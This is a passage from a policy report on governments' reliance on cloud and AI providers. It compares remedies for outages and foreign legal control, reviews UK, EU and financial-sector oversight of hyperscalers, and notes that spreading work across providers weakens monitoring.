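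Moving large stores of data is slow, but it is not usually the main obstacle to switching providers. Copying 1,000 terabytes over a 10-gigabit connection takes a little over nine days. At five cents a gigabyte, a typical list price for large transfers, the move would cost $50,000, which may well be less than the cost of the engineers' time.

Training jobs are hard to move because thousands of chips have to stay synchronised, as Cruzes explained. Developers regularly save the state of a partly trained model so they can restart after a fault. For the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier, the saved state might take up about 6 terabytes, which the same connection could copy in 80 minutes. Finding 20,000 suitable chips in one place at another provider would be much harder.

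For most public services, an interruption to inference is more urgent than one to training. A 15-hour stop in training means the model is finished a day late, while caseworkers who rely on a hosted model may have to leave claims unread if it stops for six hours. Hosted models can be easier to replace, because some developers sell the same model through several clouds. Claude, for example, is available through AWS, Google and Microsoft. An agency would still have to test the model on each cloud and check the terms on stored prompts. Changing clouds does not help if the problem is with the developer, as when federal agencies had to drop Claude in 2026.

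### What each remedy protects against

Governments have several ways to depend less on one provider, and each protects against different kinds of interruption. The table's ratings are judgements based on the cases above and in earlier sections, since nobody has tested the remedies side by side.

| Remedy | A provider's software fails | An attack hits local data centres | US sanctions or a US court order | The developer withdraws its model |
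|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second American provider, ready to take over | Strong | Strong if its sites are elsewhere | Weak | Only if it also offers another developer's model |
| A rehearsed exit plan | Weak for an outage of hours | Useful over weeks | Useful if there is time to act | Useful if the plan includes another model |
| Government-owned computing | Strong, but the government can have its own failures | Weak with one site | Strong, except for buying new American chips | Strong for an open-weight model |
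| A sovereign cloud owned by an American company | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| A sovereign cloud run by a local company on American software | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak |

A second cloud provider reduces downtime only if the service can run on either one. Suppose each provider is down for 15 hours a year at random times. If either can run the whole service, both will be down at once for about a minute and a half a year. If the service keeps its data with one and its AI model with the other, it needs both, and will be down for nearly 30 hours. "Multi-cloud" can describe either design, so a rule requiring agencies to use several clouds could make their services less reliable.

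The minute and a half is also optimistic, because the two copies may share a login system or a network supplier. The agency also has to pay for staff who know both systems, security reviews of both, and keeping both copies of the data up to date. That may be worth it for benefit payments, but hardly for an internal newsletter. A government could instead place different departments with different providers. One failure would then stop fewer services, but each department would still have no fallback. Lord Leong told the House of Lords that departments choose their suppliers independently, so any such spread currently happens by chance.

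An exit plan sets out how a service would move, who would do the work and how long it would take. It costs less than running a second live system, but it may not work unless somebody rehearses it. None of the public-sector customers the CMA interviewed had switched, so their estimates of how long a move would take are largely untested.

Standard software makes switching cloud providers faster. Kubernetes, for instance, lets an organisation run applications in much the same way on different clouds. Identity and access management, which controls who may use what, is harder to move because each provider has its own system. An agency that uses standard interfaces gives up some of each provider's most convenient features, including many of its AI tools.

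When a government owns its computing, it controls the machines and their logs, so an auditor can see how an agency used them without a company's cooperation. No provider can suspend the service. But the government has to buy chips that quickly become outdated, keep them busy enough to justify the cost, and compete with the hyperscalers for engineers. Unit 8200 moved to Azure because its own servers did not have enough capacity.

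A government that owns its data centres can still have accidents. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon took hundreds of public systems offline and destroyed a civil service file store, which had no external backup. A fair comparison between AWS and government-owned data centres would include failures like this one.

The term "sovereign cloud" covers quite different arrangements. AWS's European Sovereign Cloud keeps data in the EU and has its own European staff and management, but AWS owns it. It could protect a ministry from access by staff abroad and from some failures at AWS's Virginia data centers, but it is much less clear that it would protect against an order under the US CLOUD Act.

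In the other common arrangement, a European company runs American software. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, does this with Microsoft's cloud in France. If sanctions stopped Microsoft from supplying Bleu, the service could probably keep running for a while, but without the updates that fix security holes. Using a supplier such as OVHcloud, which runs its own cloud in Europe, removes more of the American legal risk. Such suppliers typically have fewer AI services, though, and OVHcloud also runs AI on American chips.

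Separate clouds can also share hidden defects. After the October failure, AWS switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide, which suggests that other regions could have had the same flaw. Two regions would be unlikely to fail that way at the same time, but a faulty update sent to every copy of the software could break them all.

Commuri's preferred policy combines these remedies. Governments would build their own capacity only for the functions most important to their legitimacy, and would require several providers and easy switching for other important services. This seems more realistic than moving everything to government capacity. The hard part is agreeing on which functions qualify for that capacity, because every department has a reason to say that its own do.

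### Competition regulators

Competition regulators can make switching providers cheaper, although preventing outages is not their main job. In July 2025 a CMA investigation recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would have allowed it to impose binding rules on their cloud services. On 31 March 2026 the CMA decided not to open those cases for the time being. Instead, it agreed voluntary steps with both companies on fees for moving data and on making their services work with rivals'. These commitments are not binding, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*.

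Six months later, the CMA reported some progress. Both companies had linked their data centres directly to rivals', starting with Google's, and dropped fees for customers moving data to another provider (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and move whole systems between them. In November it asked technical experts about these problems (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026). It plans another review in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full investigation.

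The companies started with the easier step, removing transfer fees. *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (Hogg and Bulla, 2026), by two researchers at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls that step "benignly unproductive" and urges lawmakers to address hyperscalers' bundling of products. The $50,000 example supports this view, since fees are a small part of the cost of a difficult move. Direct links between clouds may be more useful, because they make it easier to keep a second copy up to date.

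The CMA is using its binding powers on Microsoft's business software. In October it proposed strategic market status for products including Windows, Office and server software, with a final decision due by February 2027. It wants to look first at how Microsoft licenses this software to rival clouds, and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. That could help an agency that wants to run Microsoft's software on another company's servers, but it would not affect AWS.

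In November 2025 the European Commission opened two investigations into whether AWS and Azure should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, even though they do not meet the law's usual size thresholds. It also opened a third into whether the law's duties suit cloud services (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). In June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that both services should be gatekeepers.

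The European Commission planned to designate AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in November, according to Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, but by early December there was no public report that it had. Once designated, Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply. *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, a study published by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, argues that the law could then stop the two companies from restricting moves to rivals or forcing customers to use the companies' login systems. The login rule would address one of the problems that Britain's voluntary approach has yet to solve.

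ICLE (2026), an American research group, objects that designating companies below the thresholds as gatekeepers would make the term a synonym for "big". This is a fair objection about legal certainty. Amazon argues that the rules would damage Europe's competitiveness and resilience. That is harder to accept for rules on switching, since customers who can leave a provider are better placed to survive an outage.

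The Commission also announced plans in 2025 for a Cloud and AI Development Act, partly to increase Europe's data-centre capacity. By July 2026 the EU had advanced a "tech sovereignty" package that would limit the use of American clouds for sensitive government data, according to The Next Web. The limit would address foreign legal control more directly than competition law does, but it would leave governments with fewer providers to choose from.

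### Banks have an overseer for their clouds

Financial regulation comes closest to direct oversight of cloud dependence. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, consider whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and plan how they would leave the suppliers that support their most important functions.

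The EU's financial supervisors used these registers to find the suppliers whose failure would do the most damage. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Each now has a lead overseer that can demand documents, inspect the company's premises and recommend changes. If a company refuses to cooperate with these inquiries, the overseer can impose daily penalties of up to 1 per cent of the company's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.

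The recommendations are not binding. If a provider ignores one, national regulators can, as a last resort, make a bank suspend or end its use of the service, but they would hesitate to do so if the bank needed months to move off the service.

Britain has a similar system for finance. On the day of the AWS outage, which also disrupted Lloyds Bank, lawmakers asked the government to explain delays in implementing it (Gerace (2025), in *UK govt pressed on safeguards for financial firms after Amazon server outage*).

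Neither the American nor the British rules for government cloud services give a public authority the job of mapping which services depend on which provider and objecting when too many choose the same one. FedRAMP reviews the security of one service at a time and has no duty to consider what would happen if half of federal agencies lost the same provider. Britain's security rules for cloud providers also apply to each company separately. Lord Leong said the British government was working to treat the biggest providers as critical national infrastructure, with requirements for backups and incident response, but these requirements would not give any authority that job either.

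A government could copy much of the financial supervisors' system without new technology. It would first need a register of which departments use which providers, because the supervisors could not have chosen 19 critical companies without knowing who used them. For AI, the register would need to record each service's cloud provider, region and model developer. Someone outside the departments would also need the power to make them rehearse their exit plans, since a department that knows its plan is weak has little reason to test it in public.

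### More providers, less for each to see

Spreading work between providers makes it harder to monitor. If the benefits agency runs everything on AWS, AWS's bills show all the chips the agency uses, and one set of logs can cover all its prompts. If the agency splits the work between AWS, Google and its own servers, AWS and Google each see only part of the work, and neither sees the agency's servers. A customer can use the same gaps to hide a large training run, a risk noted in the proposals for customer checks.

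The loss is less obvious for hosted models. Suppose a police force uses a model to build profiles of protesters and splits its requests evenly between two clouds. A classifier that checks each request separately would work as well as before, but one that looks for unusual numbers of similar requests might miss the pattern because each cloud would receive only half of them.

A second provider also divides the power to interrupt a service. A government that has a working alternative is harder to coerce, whether by sanctions like those on the International Criminal Court or by a supplier in a contract dispute. It is also harder to stop when it acts unlawfully. Israel's defence ministry could shift work to Amazon and Google after Microsoft acted, and another ministry could use the same option to keep hospitals running.

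A national auditor could recover much of the lost information by collecting every provider's bills and requiring agencies to keep one combined log under their own control. The combined record would be sensitive, because a foreign intelligence service or hacker who obtained it could see where all the government's AI ran. It would also omit any provider that agencies had not disclosed using.
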